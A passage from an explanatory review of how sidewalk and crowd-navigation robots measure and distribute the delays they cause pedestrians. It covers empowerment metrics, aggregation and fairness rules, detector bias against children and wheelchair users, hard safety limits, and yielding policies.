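Here z is the person's situation, u is the action they take, z′ is their situation a moment later, and ω is the rule they use to choose actions. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first H measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do, and the second measures how uncertain the observer remains after seeing the result. Empowerment is high when a person has many possible actions and each leads somewhere different.

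Suppose someone can stand still or step forward, left or right. These four actions have four different results, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a robot blocks the way forward, trying to step forward has the same result as standing still. That leaves three different results, or 1.58 bits. If the robot blocks the left as well, empowerment drops to 1 bit.

Nobody can calculate empowerment exactly for people moving freely in a crowd, so van der Heiden and colleagues estimate it with three neural networks. One proposes actions the person might take, another predicts the results, and the third infers the action from the result. If the third network is accurate, the person's actions are making a difference. The combined reward weights empowerment at 0.75 and the standard reward at 0.25. The team chose these weights for their effect on the robot's success rate and its distance from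 people, not on people's travel times.

Empowerment is attractive because it requires neither a no-robot baseline nor any knowledge of where people are going, but it is only a substitute for delay. The formula covers only one step ahead, so it doesn't account for a robot that is about to block the only curb ramp at the end of the street. The software also treats everyone as able to move in any direction. A wheelchair user can't step sideways, so a robot directly ahead removes more of their options than the software estimates.

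Thirty people then tried the robots in a simulator, each controlling one of the pedestrians, and rated the robot's social performance from 1 to 10. SCR got the highest ratings. The difference among the three methods was statistically significant, but the team published the scores only as a box plot. The invisible-trained robot and SARL had almost the same median, even though SARL had delayed people in the earlier tests. People may have been judging something besides delay. For example, the invisible-trained robot began moving away before the person started walking.

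### Empowerment as a test

Five years later, Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (*In Search of a Lost Metric*, 2025) used empowerment to judge robots rather than train them. They ran 500 simulated trials with each of four methods. Empowerment fell as the robot and the people converged on the middle of a circle, and rose again as they separated. It also fell as the crowd grew. This matches intuition, but it means the score depends on how crowded the place is as well as on what the robot does. To separate the two, a tester would again need a run without the robot.

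A worse problem with the metric is that a trial ends when the robot hits somebody, so the average leaves out whatever would have happened next. Baddam and colleagues acknowledge that methods with low success rates can therefore score well on empowerment. One of their four robots drove straight toward its goal at a constant speed and succeeded in 5% of trials. They recommend using empowerment alongside other metrics, and call for studies with real participants to test whether it matches how people perceive a robot.

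*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes measuring the range of goals a person can attain, partly because the original empowerment formula is hard to compute. Its measure also accounts for what people know about the machine's actions. On a sidewalk, this might better capture the situation of a blind pedestrian who has a clear way around the robot but doesn't know which side is clear.

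### Minimally intrusive navigation in dense crowds

*Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2023) builds a no-robot baseline into a planner that runs on a real robot. For each route the robot might take over the next few seconds, the planner predicts where people would walk if they were avoiding only one another, and where they would walk if they were also avoiding the robot. The penalty is the distance between the two predictions for the person the robot would disturb most. Because both predictions include the other pedestrians, the robot isn't penalized for crowding that would have happened anyway.

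A second penalty covers the rest of the trip, where predictions about individuals become unreliable. It estimates the flow of people who would have walked through the space the robot will occupy. This at least penalizes the robot for obstructing people it never meets individually.

The planner is designed to allow for people who haven't noticed the robot. It treats a person as aware if the robot is within 10 meters and 90 degrees of the direction their body faces, or within 60 degrees of their gaze. It predicts that aware people will cooperate and unaware people will keep walking as they were. As a result, a blind person facing the robot counts as aware, and someone absorbed in a phone may add nothing to the disturbance penalty because the planner predicts that they won't change course. The design relies on a separate collision check to protect people like that.

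The team tested the robot 12 times on a path about 3 meters wide between two university canteens. In six runs with the main flow of people, it always reached the end. In six runs against the flow, it ran out of time once, froze five times and had 36 close face-to-face encounters. It never hit anyone. About 1,500 pedestrians interacted with the robot, but the team does not report how long it delayed them.

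One of their demonstrations shows why that figure would have been useful. The robot headed for a narrow gap between two people and held its course until they moved apart to let it through. The team presents this as successful negotiation, and it may have been, but only the pedestrians gave way.

### Limiting the robot's own inconvenience

A courtesy term puts no limit on how much the robot gives up. Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, object that a robot with such a term may back away or freeze in order to spare other people. They give the robot an inconvenience budget instead:

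(cost of the planned path − cost of the ideal path) / cost of the ideal path ≤ β

The ideal path is the one the robot would take if nobody else were there. This baseline is the reverse of a no-robot baseline, since it measures how much people worsen the robot's path. In their experiments β was 0.2, so the robot's plan could be at most 20% worse than the ideal. They also penalized late maneuvers more than early ones, so that the robot would turn in good time and show people which side it would pass on.

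In simulated head-on meetings, this method split the work of avoiding a collision more evenly than several others. A robot following social forces moved aside too late, and a very cautious one froze, so in both cases the person did most of the swerving. Limiting how much the robot sacrifices can therefore sometimes help pedestrians.

It can also rule out the considerate choice. If the budget applied to travel time in the sidewalk example, the robot's ideal trip would take 10 seconds and the longest acceptable one 12. Waiting takes 16 seconds, so the robot would have to pass however long it delayed the wheelchair user. The budget would have to rise to 0.6 before the robot could wait. (Geldenbott and Leung's formula uses distance and changes of speed rather than travel time, and applies to each 2.5-second plan, so their robot might behave differently.)

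Splitting the effort of avoiding a collision evenly between a robot and a person is fair only if avoiding the other is equally hard for both. In one of Geldenbott and Leung's scenes, another pedestrian left the robot little room to move, so the person it was meeting had to swerve more. On a sidewalk, the person may have no room to swerve.

### Simulated people who yield too readily

A delay term is accurate only if simulated people lose about as much time as real people would. Most simulated people follow ORCA or a similar model, so they react promptly, dodge efficiently and lose very little time. Suppose a simulator represents the wheelchair user as a disk that slides out of the way and loses 1 second instead of 7. With λ at 1, PASS now costs 11 and WAIT costs 16, so the robot passes. The designer would have to raise λ above 6 to make the robot wait, but nothing in the simulation would show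 that this was necessary.

Tan and colleagues show how sensitive pedestrian delay is to assumptions about people. They ran each scene with and without a robot, and used the same 202 simulated personalities twice, once relaxed and once facing a deadline. The deadline alone reversed 8.6% of the pairwise rankings of robots by their own travel time, and 22.4% of those by average pedestrian delay. An engineer who trains a robot on delay among unhurried people may therefore pick the wrong design for a station at rush hour.

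*Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) makes its simulated people ignore the robot, which prevents the robot from exploiting them but leaves no delay to penalize. *HiCrowd* (2026) tests its robot among recorded pedestrians, who can't react to it, and simulated ones, who do. The varied crowds that Shen and colleagues use look more promising for training with a delay term, because the robot can't count on everyone to move out of its way.

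Delays can also be too long to measure. Sun and colleagues' planner looks 1 second ahead, and Zhou, Qi and colleagues' canteen robot looked 4 seconds ahead at individual people. A wheelchair user who has to back up to a driveway may need longer than that. Even in full simulated trips, Tan and colleagues can calculate a delay only for pedestrians who finish both runs. They could do so for nearly everyone, so this hardly affects their results. But if a designer used the same calculation as a training reward, a robot that trapped someone until the end of the run would receive no penalty for it.

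### Baselines nobody can observe on a street

In a simulator, an engineer can measure the delay a robot causes by running the same scene with and without it. On a real sidewalk, each person makes the trip only once, so the robot's software has to estimate how long the trip would have taken without the robot.

Measuring delay against an average walking speed can penalize the robot too much or too little. At an average of 1.34 meters per second, a 20-meter stretch takes 14.9 seconds. An older person who walks at 0.8 meters per second needs 25 seconds, so the robot is penalized for about 10 seconds of delay it didn't cause. A commuter who walks at 1.6 meters per second would normally take 12.5 seconds. If the robot delays the commuter by 2 seconds, the trip takes 14.5 seconds, which is still faster than the baseline, so the robot isn't penalized.

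Measuring each person's speed before they meet the robot would be better, but it still fails if the person saw the robot from far away and had already slowed down or crossed the street. As robots become common, more people may do this, and the software would come to treat their cautious behavior as normal.

A designer can avoid the problem by rewarding something the robot can observe, such as yielding, as Vaglio and colleagues do. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) instead proposes measuring how much of the avoiding each party does. But neither approach measures lost time. A robot that stops in the narrowest part of a sidewalk would earn the yielding reward while people queued to get around it.

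### Robots that stay away from crowds

The easiest way for a robot to avoid a charge for delaying people is to go where there are none. The route search in Zhou, Qi and colleagues' planner already adds costs for moving against or across a dense flow, partly to steer the robot away from crowded areas. Cities would often want this, but it may also mean slower deliveries for customers who live on busy streets and more robots on quiet streets with narrow sidewalks. None of the experiments described here measured this effect, so its size is unknown.

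In an invented example, a robot can take a busy street, where the trip lasts 300 seconds and it delays 40 people by 1 second each, or a quiet street, where the trip lasts 330 seconds and it delays one wheelchair user by 8 seconds. With λ at 1, the busy street costs 340 and the quiet one costs 338, so the robot takes the quiet street. Total pedestrian delay falls from 40 seconds to 8, and the wheelchair user bears all of it.

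## Adding up costs across different people

In the two-street example, the robot adds up everyone's delay and takes the quiet street, where it delays one wheelchair user by 8 seconds, rather than the busy street, where it would delay 40 people by 1 second each. If the objective counted only the longest delay, the busy street would total 300 + 1 = 301 and the quiet one 330 + 8 = 338, so the robot would take the busy street. The two calculations use the same delays and the same weight λ, and differ only in how they combine the delays.

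Every objective that covers more than one person contains a rule for combining their costs, even if nobody chose it on purpose. The standard reward, for example, counts only the nearest person.

### The mean, the sum and the worst case

On the narrow sidewalk, the robot saves 6 seconds by passing, while the commuter loses 0 seconds, the older walker 2 and the wheelchair user 7. If a second of the robot's time counts the same as a second of a person's, three common rules give these results:

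| Rule | Pedestrians' cost if the robot passes | Robot's choice | Weight on robot time at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 3 s | PASS | 0.5 |
| Total delay | 9 s | WAIT | 1.5 |
| Longest delay | 7 s | WAIT | 1.17 |

The last column is the pedestrians' cost divided by the robot's 6 seconds. When costs are summed, the robot passes if the designer counts a second of its time as more than 1.5 seconds of a pedestrian's, which means setting λ below 0.67. That might be reasonable for a robot carrying urgent medicine, but it is harder to defend for one delivering a meal.

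The mean depends on whom the software counts. If three people lose an average of 3 seconds and the software also counts seven people across the street who lose no time, the mean falls to 0.9 seconds, though nobody is better off. The mean also stays at 3 seconds whether three people or thirty lose 3 seconds each. This makes it useful for comparing robots in crowds of different sizes, but a poor objective.

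Adding up delays accounts for how many people are delayed, but many tiny delays can outweigh a long one. If seventy people each lose a tenth of a second, which none of them would notice, their total delay equals the wheelchair user's 7 seconds.

The worst-case rule counts only the person with the longest delay, so once the wheelchair user has lost 7 seconds, the robot can hold up the other two for 7 seconds each without raising its cost. A designer can fix this by comparing plans by their longest delay, then by their second longest if those are equal, and so on. Even then, one bad estimate of one person's delay can decide what the robot does.

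### Priority for people who are already worse off

None of these rules takes account of how well off people were before they met the robot. Prioritarianism does. It is the view that "benefiting people matters more the worse off those people are", a definition by the philosopher Derek Parfit that Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) quote in *Fair navigation planning*. They write the rule as maximizing

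g(u₁) + g(u₂) + …

where each u is one person's wellbeing and g is a curve that flattens as wellbeing rises, such as the square root.

To apply this to the sidewalk, suppose we could score how well off each person is, in units where losing a second costs one point. The starting scores here are invented:

| | Score before | Score if the robot passes | Fall in the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 100 | 100 | 0 |
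| Older walker | 49 | 47 | 0.14 |
| Wheelchair user | 16 | 9 | 1.00 |

If the robot passes, the total loss is 1.14. The same 7 seconds would have counted for only 0.36 if the commuter had lost them all. If the robot waits, its customer loses 6 seconds. A customer who starts at 100, like the commuter, falls to 94, for a loss of 0.30. The robot therefore waits, and the designer would have to give its time a weight of about 3.8, instead of 1.5, for it to pass.

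The obvious difficulty is getting the scores. A simpler rule squares each person's delay before adding, which gives 0 + 4 + 49 = 53 for passing. A long delay then counts for much more than several short ones, and the robot doesn't need anyone's score. In the two-street example, the total is 300 + 40 = 340 for the busy street and 330 + 64 = 394 for the quiet one, so the robot takes the busy street and doesn't delay the wheelchair user. But this rule is only a partial substitute for prioritarianism, because a 2-second delay counts for 4 whether the person is a healthy commuter or someone who finds standing painful.

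### Principles written for a rescue robot

Brandão and colleagues also translated other theories of fair distribution into formulas for a route planner. Their example was an imaginary drone using census data to search Oxford, England, for survivors of a disaster. In the table, p(a) is the share of the people found along the route who belong to group a, such as an age group. The last column gives a version of each principle for delays.

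| Principle | For the rescue drone | For a robot that delays people |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | p(a) equals the group's share of the city's population | Every group has the same average delay |
| Maximin | Maximize the smallest p(a) | Minimize the longest delay |
| Guaranteed minimum | p(a) > φ for every group | Nobody's delay exceeds a limit |
| Priority | Maximize the sum of g(p(a)) | Count a delay for more if the person is worse off |

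The designer sets the threshold φ. If φ is 0.1, every age group must make up more than a tenth of the people found. Brandão and colleagues wrote similar formulas for places, based on how often the robot visits each one. In another of their rules, the designer picks a target mix, such as 20% younger people and 80% older people.

The drone distributes a benefit and fails people when it stays away, so its rule guarantees them a minimum. The equivalent rule for a delivery robot sets a maximum delay, because the robot mostly burdens pedestrians by getting in their way. On the narrow sidewalk, a 5-second limit would make the robot wait no matter how much weight its own time had, while a 7-second limit would let it pass. The robot also benefits customers, who want their deliveries, and a rule that protects pedestrians on one street may slow service for customers there.

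Brandão and colleagues then simulated the drone. A thorough search of about one square kilometer around its base in the city center found mostly students. More than half of the people it reached were aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% of the city's population. Their planner cut that share to between 17% and 22%, and one of its routes found slightly more people than the thorough search. Routes fairer than that one found fewer people, because older residents lived farther out and more thinly spread.

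In the simulations, when the planner aimed for equal numbers of men and women, the drone found fewer of both than when it aimed for the city's actual ratio. When the planner corrected for ethnicity, the route was still skewed by age and gender. So a designer who equalizes one characteristic can't assume that the others will be equalized too.

Most route planners add up a cost for each step, but the fairness of a step depends on whom the robot has already met. Brandão and colleagues tried an approximation that scored each small area separately, and the resulting route was about twice as unfair by their measure. The worst-case rule for delays has the same problem. Another second of delay matters only if it falls on the person who has lost the most time so far, so the software has to keep a running total for each person. A plain sum doesn't require this record, which may be partly why engineers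 like it.

### When equality makes everyone slower

Equality has a well-known flaw that is easy to reproduce on a sidewalk. One formula that Brandão and colleagues give for two people subtracts a penalty for the gap between them. In terms of delays, the cost is

d₁ + d₂ + α × |d₁ − d₂|

where α sets how much inequality matters. Suppose the robot can't avoid holding up the wheelchair user for 7 seconds, while the commuter loses nothing. The cost is 7 + 7α. If the robot also blocks the commuter for 7 seconds, the cost is 14. With α above 1, the robot does better by blocking the commuter, which helps nobody.

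Asano, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Filter for Fair-Delay Multi-Robot Navigation*, equalized delays among robots instead of people. They defined a robot's delay as its travel time minus the time it would have taken if it could ignore the other robots, and they measured unfairness as the variance of these delays, the average squared distance from the mean. By that measure, delays of 7, 7 and 7 seconds are fairer than the PASS delays of 0, 2 and 7, with a variance of zero instead of 8.7. Because delays can be equal but long, the team rewarded speed as well as fairness.

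In their system, each robot keeps a running estimate of how much it has lost by cooperating, which they call its "patience", and sends it to its neighbors. A separate part of the software decides whether the robot moves or stands still, and it is rewarded for choosing to stand still when nearby robots have been more patient and can make progress as a result.

In one test, 12 simulated robots crossed a map from its corners among 25 obstacles. Adding the fairness software cut the variance from 134 to 75. It also cut the average delay from 25.2 time steps to 19.5 and raised the success rate from 78% to 86%. Fairness and efficiency improved together here because robots that took turns got stuck less often. However, variance rose in two of the team's 12 settings, and the team calculated it only for runs in which every robot arrived.

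A robot has no record of how long other robots have already delayed a pedestrian. A wheelchair user who meets ten robots a day and loses 7 seconds to each loses over a minute, but no single robot's objective would count more than 7 seconds of it. A fleet could keep a running total only by recognizing the same person from one street to the next, and most people would probably rather lose the minute than be tracked that way.

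### How unevenly the delay falls

The choice of rule matters most when a few people bear most of the delay. Tan and colleagues, who compared the late swerver, the early yielder and the ORCA robot, measured this with the worst-decile delay, the average added delay of the tenth of pedestrians who lost the most time. (In a group of ten or fewer, this is just the longest delay.)

Their experiment covered 104 combinations of encounter type, available width, crowd density and robot speed, with three starting arrangements for each. They ran each of the three robots among eight populations in every arrangement, for 7,488 runs, plus 2,496 baseline runs without a robot.

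| | Late swerver | Early yielder | ORCA robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean added delay | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Worst-decile delay | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

For every robot, the worst-decile delay was about four times the mean. An operator that advertised the late swerver's average delay of 1.25 seconds would mislead people about the delays of the unluckiest tenth. But the three robots ranked in the same order on both measures.

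Changing the pedestrians had a larger effect on the rankings. Tan and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, choose how each person in 600 synthetic personal records would react in eight encounters with a robot. They converted the answers into seven settings for the simulated pedestrian, including preferred speed, clearance and willingness to yield. The eight populations included people in a hurry, people with mobility limitations, cautious people and people who distrust robots.

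Giving the simulated people a deadline reversed 22.4% of the rankings by mean delay and 23.9% of those by worst-decile delay. With the deadline, the late swerver and the ORCA robot caused less delay, while the early yielder caused more. Across all pairs of populations, 8.7% of the rankings by robot travel time reversed, compared with 25.8% for mean delay and 24.8% for worst-decile delay. Testing a robot in one kind of crowd is therefore a fairly good guide to its speed in other crowds, but a much worse guide to how much it will delay people.

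Robots' delays differed more between populations in narrow spaces. On average, a robot's mean delay varied between populations by 2.23 seconds where the available width was 1.8 meters and by 0.50 seconds where it was 4.2 meters. This pattern came partly from runs in which a robot failed. When the team kept only the settings that all three robots completed, the differences no longer shrank steadily as the width increased.

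The populations are synthetic, and nobody checked the language model's answers against real people meeting robots. The percentages also depend on modeling choices. In a smaller set of scenes, a simpler way of turning answers into movement raised the reversal rate for mean delay from 24.5% to 37.5%. In another small set, replacing ORCA with a different walking model raised it from 10.5% to 35.2%. But pedestrian rankings were less stable than robot-time rankings under both walking models, so that finding is more reliable than the percentages.

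### People the sensors miss

Tan and colleagues gave their robots perfect information about everyone nearby. A real robot has to detect people with its sensors, and anyone it misses adds nothing to the sum, the mean or the maximum. Giving that person a higher weight doesn't help, because the software has no estimate of their delay to multiply.

Children are at particular risk of this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images from car-mounted cameras. These are the average shares of people that the detectors missed:

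| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Daytime | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% |

Even one of the most accurate detectors, Cascade R-CNN, missed 27% of children but only 5% of adults. The images contained just 591 children, compared with more than 19,000 adults, but all eight detectors missed a higher share of children than adults on all four sets of images. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. In daylight, the detectors missed women and men at about the same rate, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The average difference by skin tone was not significant.

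In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) found that all 24 of the leading methods at the time missed children more often than adults. The gap seems to persist, since *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) still describes children as harder to detect, citing other recent studies.

Detectors also do worse with some postures. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the newer YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians. The detectors were more likely to miss people who were seen from the side or whose legs were together, as they often are when someone is standing still. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A person who has stopped beside a parked bicycle to let a robot by could easily meet all of these conditions.

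These miss rates don't apply directly to sidewalk robots. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look small in the image, but a child 2 meters from a delivery robot doesn't look small. A robot also takes many images during an encounter, so it has several chances to detect someone. And a laser scanner may register a child as an obstacle even if the software doesn't recognize a person. That should prevent a collision, but the robot's objective won't include the child's comfort or time if the software mistakes the child for an object.

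There is less evidence on wheelchair users. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that an established collection of more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids covers only indoor places such as hospitals. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) have since published *PMMA*, an outdoor collection in which volunteers used wheelchairs, canes and walkers, and tested seven detectors on it. They label a person pushing a wheelchair, the person sitting in it and the pair together as separate categories. Software that recognizes only the pair would add one person's delay to the total instead of two people's.

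### Weighting vulnerable people more

Even if the sensors detect everyone, a designer could count some people's seconds for more than others'. The main argument for this is that time is a poor measure of what people lose. The wheelchair user in the sidewalk example may spend the 7 seconds reversing to a driveway, which takes effort and some risk, while a commuter might spend them looking at a phone.

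Suppose the operator counts the robot's time double, so the 6 seconds it saves by passing are worth 12. The pedestrians' delays total 9, so the robot passes. A weight of 1.5 on the wheelchair user's 7-second delay raises the pedestrians' total to 2 + 10.5 = 12.5, and the robot waits. Unlike a penalty for inequality, this weight never gives the robot a reason to delay someone else just to make the delays more equal.

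Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) support this kind of priority in *From Learning to Relearning*. As an example of a robot acting on human values, they describe one that helps people with physical disabilities first in a crowded place. They accept treating groups differently if there is a fair reason for it. By this test, a robot may move at a different speed near older adults because they tend to walk more slowly, but it may not change its speed based on people's race.

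A robot whose objective has no weights for different people can still favor some of them. In a test of *SHINE* (2024), a navigation method for crowded places, the robot met a fast walker and a slow one at the same time. It let the fast walker go first and crossed ahead of the slow one. The slow walker reportedly wasn't disturbed, but a robot that did this all day would give way mostly to people who walk quickly.

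Hurtado and colleagues worry most about robots that learn such habits from people. A robot that imitates human pedestrians can also pick up their prejudices, and if its training data includes nobody with a mobility impairment, it may predict those people's movements badly. They also describe bias built in by hand in an earlier model, which took a pedestrian's gender as an input and never gave women the smaller of its two personal areas. A guide robot using that model would keep farther from women and might lose contact with them while guiding them.

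Hurtado and colleagues propose checking the robot after it is deployed. It would log its distances, speeds and mistakes, and software would cluster the records of similar encounters. If a cluster was too strongly related to a characteristic such as age, gender or disability, the software would subtract a penalty from the reward and retrain the policy. They argue for the idea through three imagined cases, including a cleaning robot in a shopping mall, but did not test it on a robot. They also admit that a robot rarely knows people's demographic details. Clustering without those details could still point to a possible problem, but somebody would then have to work out who was in the cluster.

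The same lack of information is a serious objection to giving more weight to vulnerable people's costs. The software would have to guess from a camera image who is disabled or old. It may recognize a wheelchair or a cane, but it won't detect a heart condition or a painful hip. Brandão and colleagues add that the data needed for fairness creates a privacy risk, and that a robot's movements could reveal personal characteristics. If robots visibly give extra room to people they classify as frail, bystanders can tell who has been classified that way.

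Group weights also rest on stereotypes, and there is now good evidence that these can fit people badly. *Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 8,883 answers from 135 people who use canes, walkers, scooters or wheelchairs. Everyone indicated whether they could get past the sidewalk barriers shown in the same 50 photographs. At least 80% of the users of a given aid agreed in only 36 of 260 combinations of photograph and aid. Among cane users, a person's general tendency to answer yes or no explained 27% of the variation, while the photograph explained only 14%. For damaged surfaces, narrow sidewalks and objects in the way, between 30% and 60% of people differed from their group in the direction opposite to its average response.

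Maia and colleagues found that after a person answered eight questions, their software predicted that person's other answers better, with its error score falling from 0.550 to 0.479. The photographs showed fixed barriers, not moving robots, but people who disagree about a cracked slab seem unlikely to all want the same thing from a delivery cart. A routing app can ask its user eight questions, but a robot meeting a stranger can't, and it would have to identify the stranger to use answers they had given elsewhere.

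A less intrusive option is for the robot to respond to what people are doing. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) describes a robot that adjusts its safety margin when a pedestrian is distracted by a phone. In a trial, eight of 12 graduate students noticed the difference in its behavior even while distracted. The study had only one pedestrian at a time. According to its discussion section, a real crowd would require "priority-based cost allocation", which again raises the problem of choosing between people.

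Squaring the delays seems the better default, since it protects whoever stands to lose the most time without ranking people by age or disability. Even with the robot's time counted double, passing saves it only 12, while the pedestrians' squared delays total 53, so the robot waits. But the software has to predict the 7-second delay correctly. If it doesn't recognize the wheelchair, it may assume that the user can sidestep and will lose only 1 second. The squared delays then total 4 + 1 = 5, so the robot passes. The robot therefore has to recognize wheelchairs even under this rule, though only to predict how their users can move.

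## Deciding who gives way

All of these ways of adding up delays let the robot go first if the designer gives its time enough weight. A designer who objects to that can add a limit that the robot may never cross, or make the robot always yield. On the narrow sidewalk, passing saves the robot 6 seconds, costs the three pedestrians 9 seconds in total, and brings the robot within 0.25 meters of someone. The robot's choice depends on the setting as well as on the type of rule:

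| Rule | Setting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | A second of robot time counts as 1 second of a person's | WAIT |
| Weight | A second of robot time counts as 2 seconds of a person's | PASS |
| Limit | Never closer than 0.2 m | PASS |
| Limit | Never closer than 0.5 m | WAIT |
| Always yield | None | WAIT |

### Trading the robot's time against a person's

In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) set a robot's priority with the ratio of two weights, the first on the person's efficiency and comfort and the second on the robot's efficiency. They used 1 to 5 when they wanted the robot to go first at a crossing and 2 to 1 when they wanted the person to go first.

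In simulation, the robot also tended to yield when the two weights were about equal. The team's explanation is that the robot was usually slower than the person, so it was more efficient for the person to go first. Equal weights favor whoever moves faster, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two paths cross at a spot 1.5 meters wide. A person walking at 1.5 meters per second clears it in 1 second, and a robot moving at 0.5 meters per second takes 3. The robot waits 1 second if the person goes first, and the person waits 3 if the robot does, so with equal weights the robot yields. If the speeds are swapped, yielding delays the robot by 3 seconds and going first delays the person by only 1, so the robot goes first. To make it yield, the designer would have to weight the person's time more than three times as heavily as the robot's.

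Che and colleagues then had 12 people aged 23 to 33 cross paths with a real robot. In one condition, a wearable device vibrated to signal who should go first. In another, the robot showed its intention only by how it moved, for example by slowing down early. In the third, it only avoided collisions.

| | Vibration and movement | Movement only | Simple avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person went in front when the person had priority | 94% | 72% | 33% |
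| Person went in front when the robot had priority | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Trust in the robot (out of 7) | 6.58 | 4.58 | 3.33 |

With simple avoidance, two-thirds of the time people didn't use the priority the robot was meant to give them, because it slowed down too late for them to notice. Vibrations from a wearable device solved this problem, but strangers on a sidewalk won't be wearing one. Participants also gave only one trust rating for each condition, so the ratings can't show whether they trusted the robot when it took priority.

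Weights that favor a person don't guarantee that the robot will give way. When the robot could communicate only through its movement, some timid participants kept their distance or let it go first. Because the robot recalculated its plan at every step, their hesitation changed the plan, and it sometimes didn't slow down for them even though the weights favored them. Bolder participants found out sooner that the robot would slow down, and they were more likely to cut in front.

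### Limits that no saving in time can override

With the standard reward, the robot on the narrow sidewalk would take up to a 27% chance of hitting someone to avoid a 6-second wait. A hard limit that forbids collisions rules out that trade, however the reward weights time against safety.

One common way to write such a limit is a control barrier function. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, use one for self-driving cars. In simplified form, the rule is

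speed at which the margin shrinks ≤ α × margin

where the margin is the distance left before the two parties are too close, and α sets how cautious the rule is. With α at 0.5 per second, a robot and a person with 2 meters of margin may approach each other at a combined 1 meter per second. At 0.4 meters they may approach at 0.2 meters per second, and at zero they may not get any closer.

The designer still has to decide how much of the avoiding the robot must do alone. Suppose the margin is 2 meters, the limit lets the pair approach each other at a combined 1 meter per second, and the person is walking toward the robot at 1.4 meters per second, the fastest they can go. Under a worst-case limit, the robot must stay within the limit without any help, so it has to back away at 0.4 meters per second. Under an even split, each party may approach at 0.5 meters per second, so the robot can keep moving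 forward and the person is supposed to slow down by 0.9 meters per second. Both versions use the same safety formula, but the even split relies on the person to slow down.

Cosner and colleagues compared these two limits with a third, in which the software learned the split from recorded driving. They ran each in 120 simulated drives of 10 seconds:

| | Worst case | Even split | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
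| Safety violations | 0.83% | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The learned split looks like the best compromise, but its safety advantage over the even split is slim, at one drive in 120 (0.83%) against three (2.5%). In the recorded driving, human drivers broke the worst-case limit 44% of the time, so a car that kept to it would often hold back where a person would go.

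Hard limits can also allow exceptions. Sometimes no available movement satisfies the limit, so Cosner and colleagues let the software break it when necessary. Designers usually attach a penalty to each violation. That penalty is another weight, so an auditor should ask how large it is.

A limit also protects people only from what it measures, so a limit on distance does nothing about delay.

### Always yielding

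A robot that always yields doesn't need a weight for anyone's time, and it doesn't have to work out who is old or disabled. People can also learn the rule quickly. Its main weakness is that the robot may never get a turn on a busy sidewalk.

If people arrive at random, the robot's average wait for a gap is

(e^(qT) − 1) / q − T

where q is the number of people arriving per second and T is the length of the gap it needs, in seconds. Traffic engineers use the same formula for pedestrians waiting to cross a road without signals. For a robot that needs a 6-second gap:

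| One person arrives every | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 1 second | 6.6 minutes |

With four times as many people, the robot waits about 50 times as long. An operator may accept that delay for a parcel, but if the robot waits in the walking area, pedestrians have to go around it. The early-yielding robot that Tan and colleagues simulated still added about a second to the average pedestrian's walk.

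Yielding to one person can also put the robot in another's way. In a simulation in *Responsibility and Engagement*, a robot met two people, Alice and Bob, walking toward it with Alice slightly ahead. When the robot's goal was directly behind them, it avoided Alice by turning toward Bob, who then had to do most of the work of avoiding a collision. When it went around both of them on one side, it avoided the conflict with Bob. A rule to always yield is therefore incomplete unless the designer also specifies whom the robot should yield to and how far ahead it has to look.

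### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stop when nobody has asked it to yield. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analyzed this "freezing robot problem" in 2010. According to the summary in *Beyond Omakase* (Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues, 2025), a planner that puts safety first enlarges the zone it keeps clear around each pedestrian until the zones block every path, including some the robot could have used.

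Suppose two people are walking toward a robot in a hallway with 1.2 meters between them, and the robot needs 0.6 meters to get through. The planner can't predict exactly where they will be, so it widens each person's zone by 0.1 meters on each side for every second it predicts ahead. This narrows the predicted gap by 0.2 meters for each of those seconds. If the robot will reach them in 4 seconds, the predicted gap is 0.4 meters, so the robot stops, even though the real gap may still be 1.2 meters when they meet.

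Better predictions would fix that case, but they wouldn't help if the two people were walking 0.2 meters apart. Two people that close together normally make room for someone coming the other way. A planner that assumes they won't will find the way blocked, even if its other predictions are perfect.

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, assuming that each adjusts to the others. If the planner predicts that the two people in the hallway will each move aside 0.2 meters, the gap becomes 0.6 meters and the robot can go through. According to Che and colleagues, Trautman later used the method to steer a robot through a crowded cafeteria.

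The robot then avoids freezing without changing course, while both people step aside. If one of them can't sidestep, that person has to stop or turn. When the robot drives at the gap and people part because it is coming, its data can record this as cooperation and make the prediction look better than it was. Van der Heiden and colleagues blamed this way of driving for the delays SARL caused.

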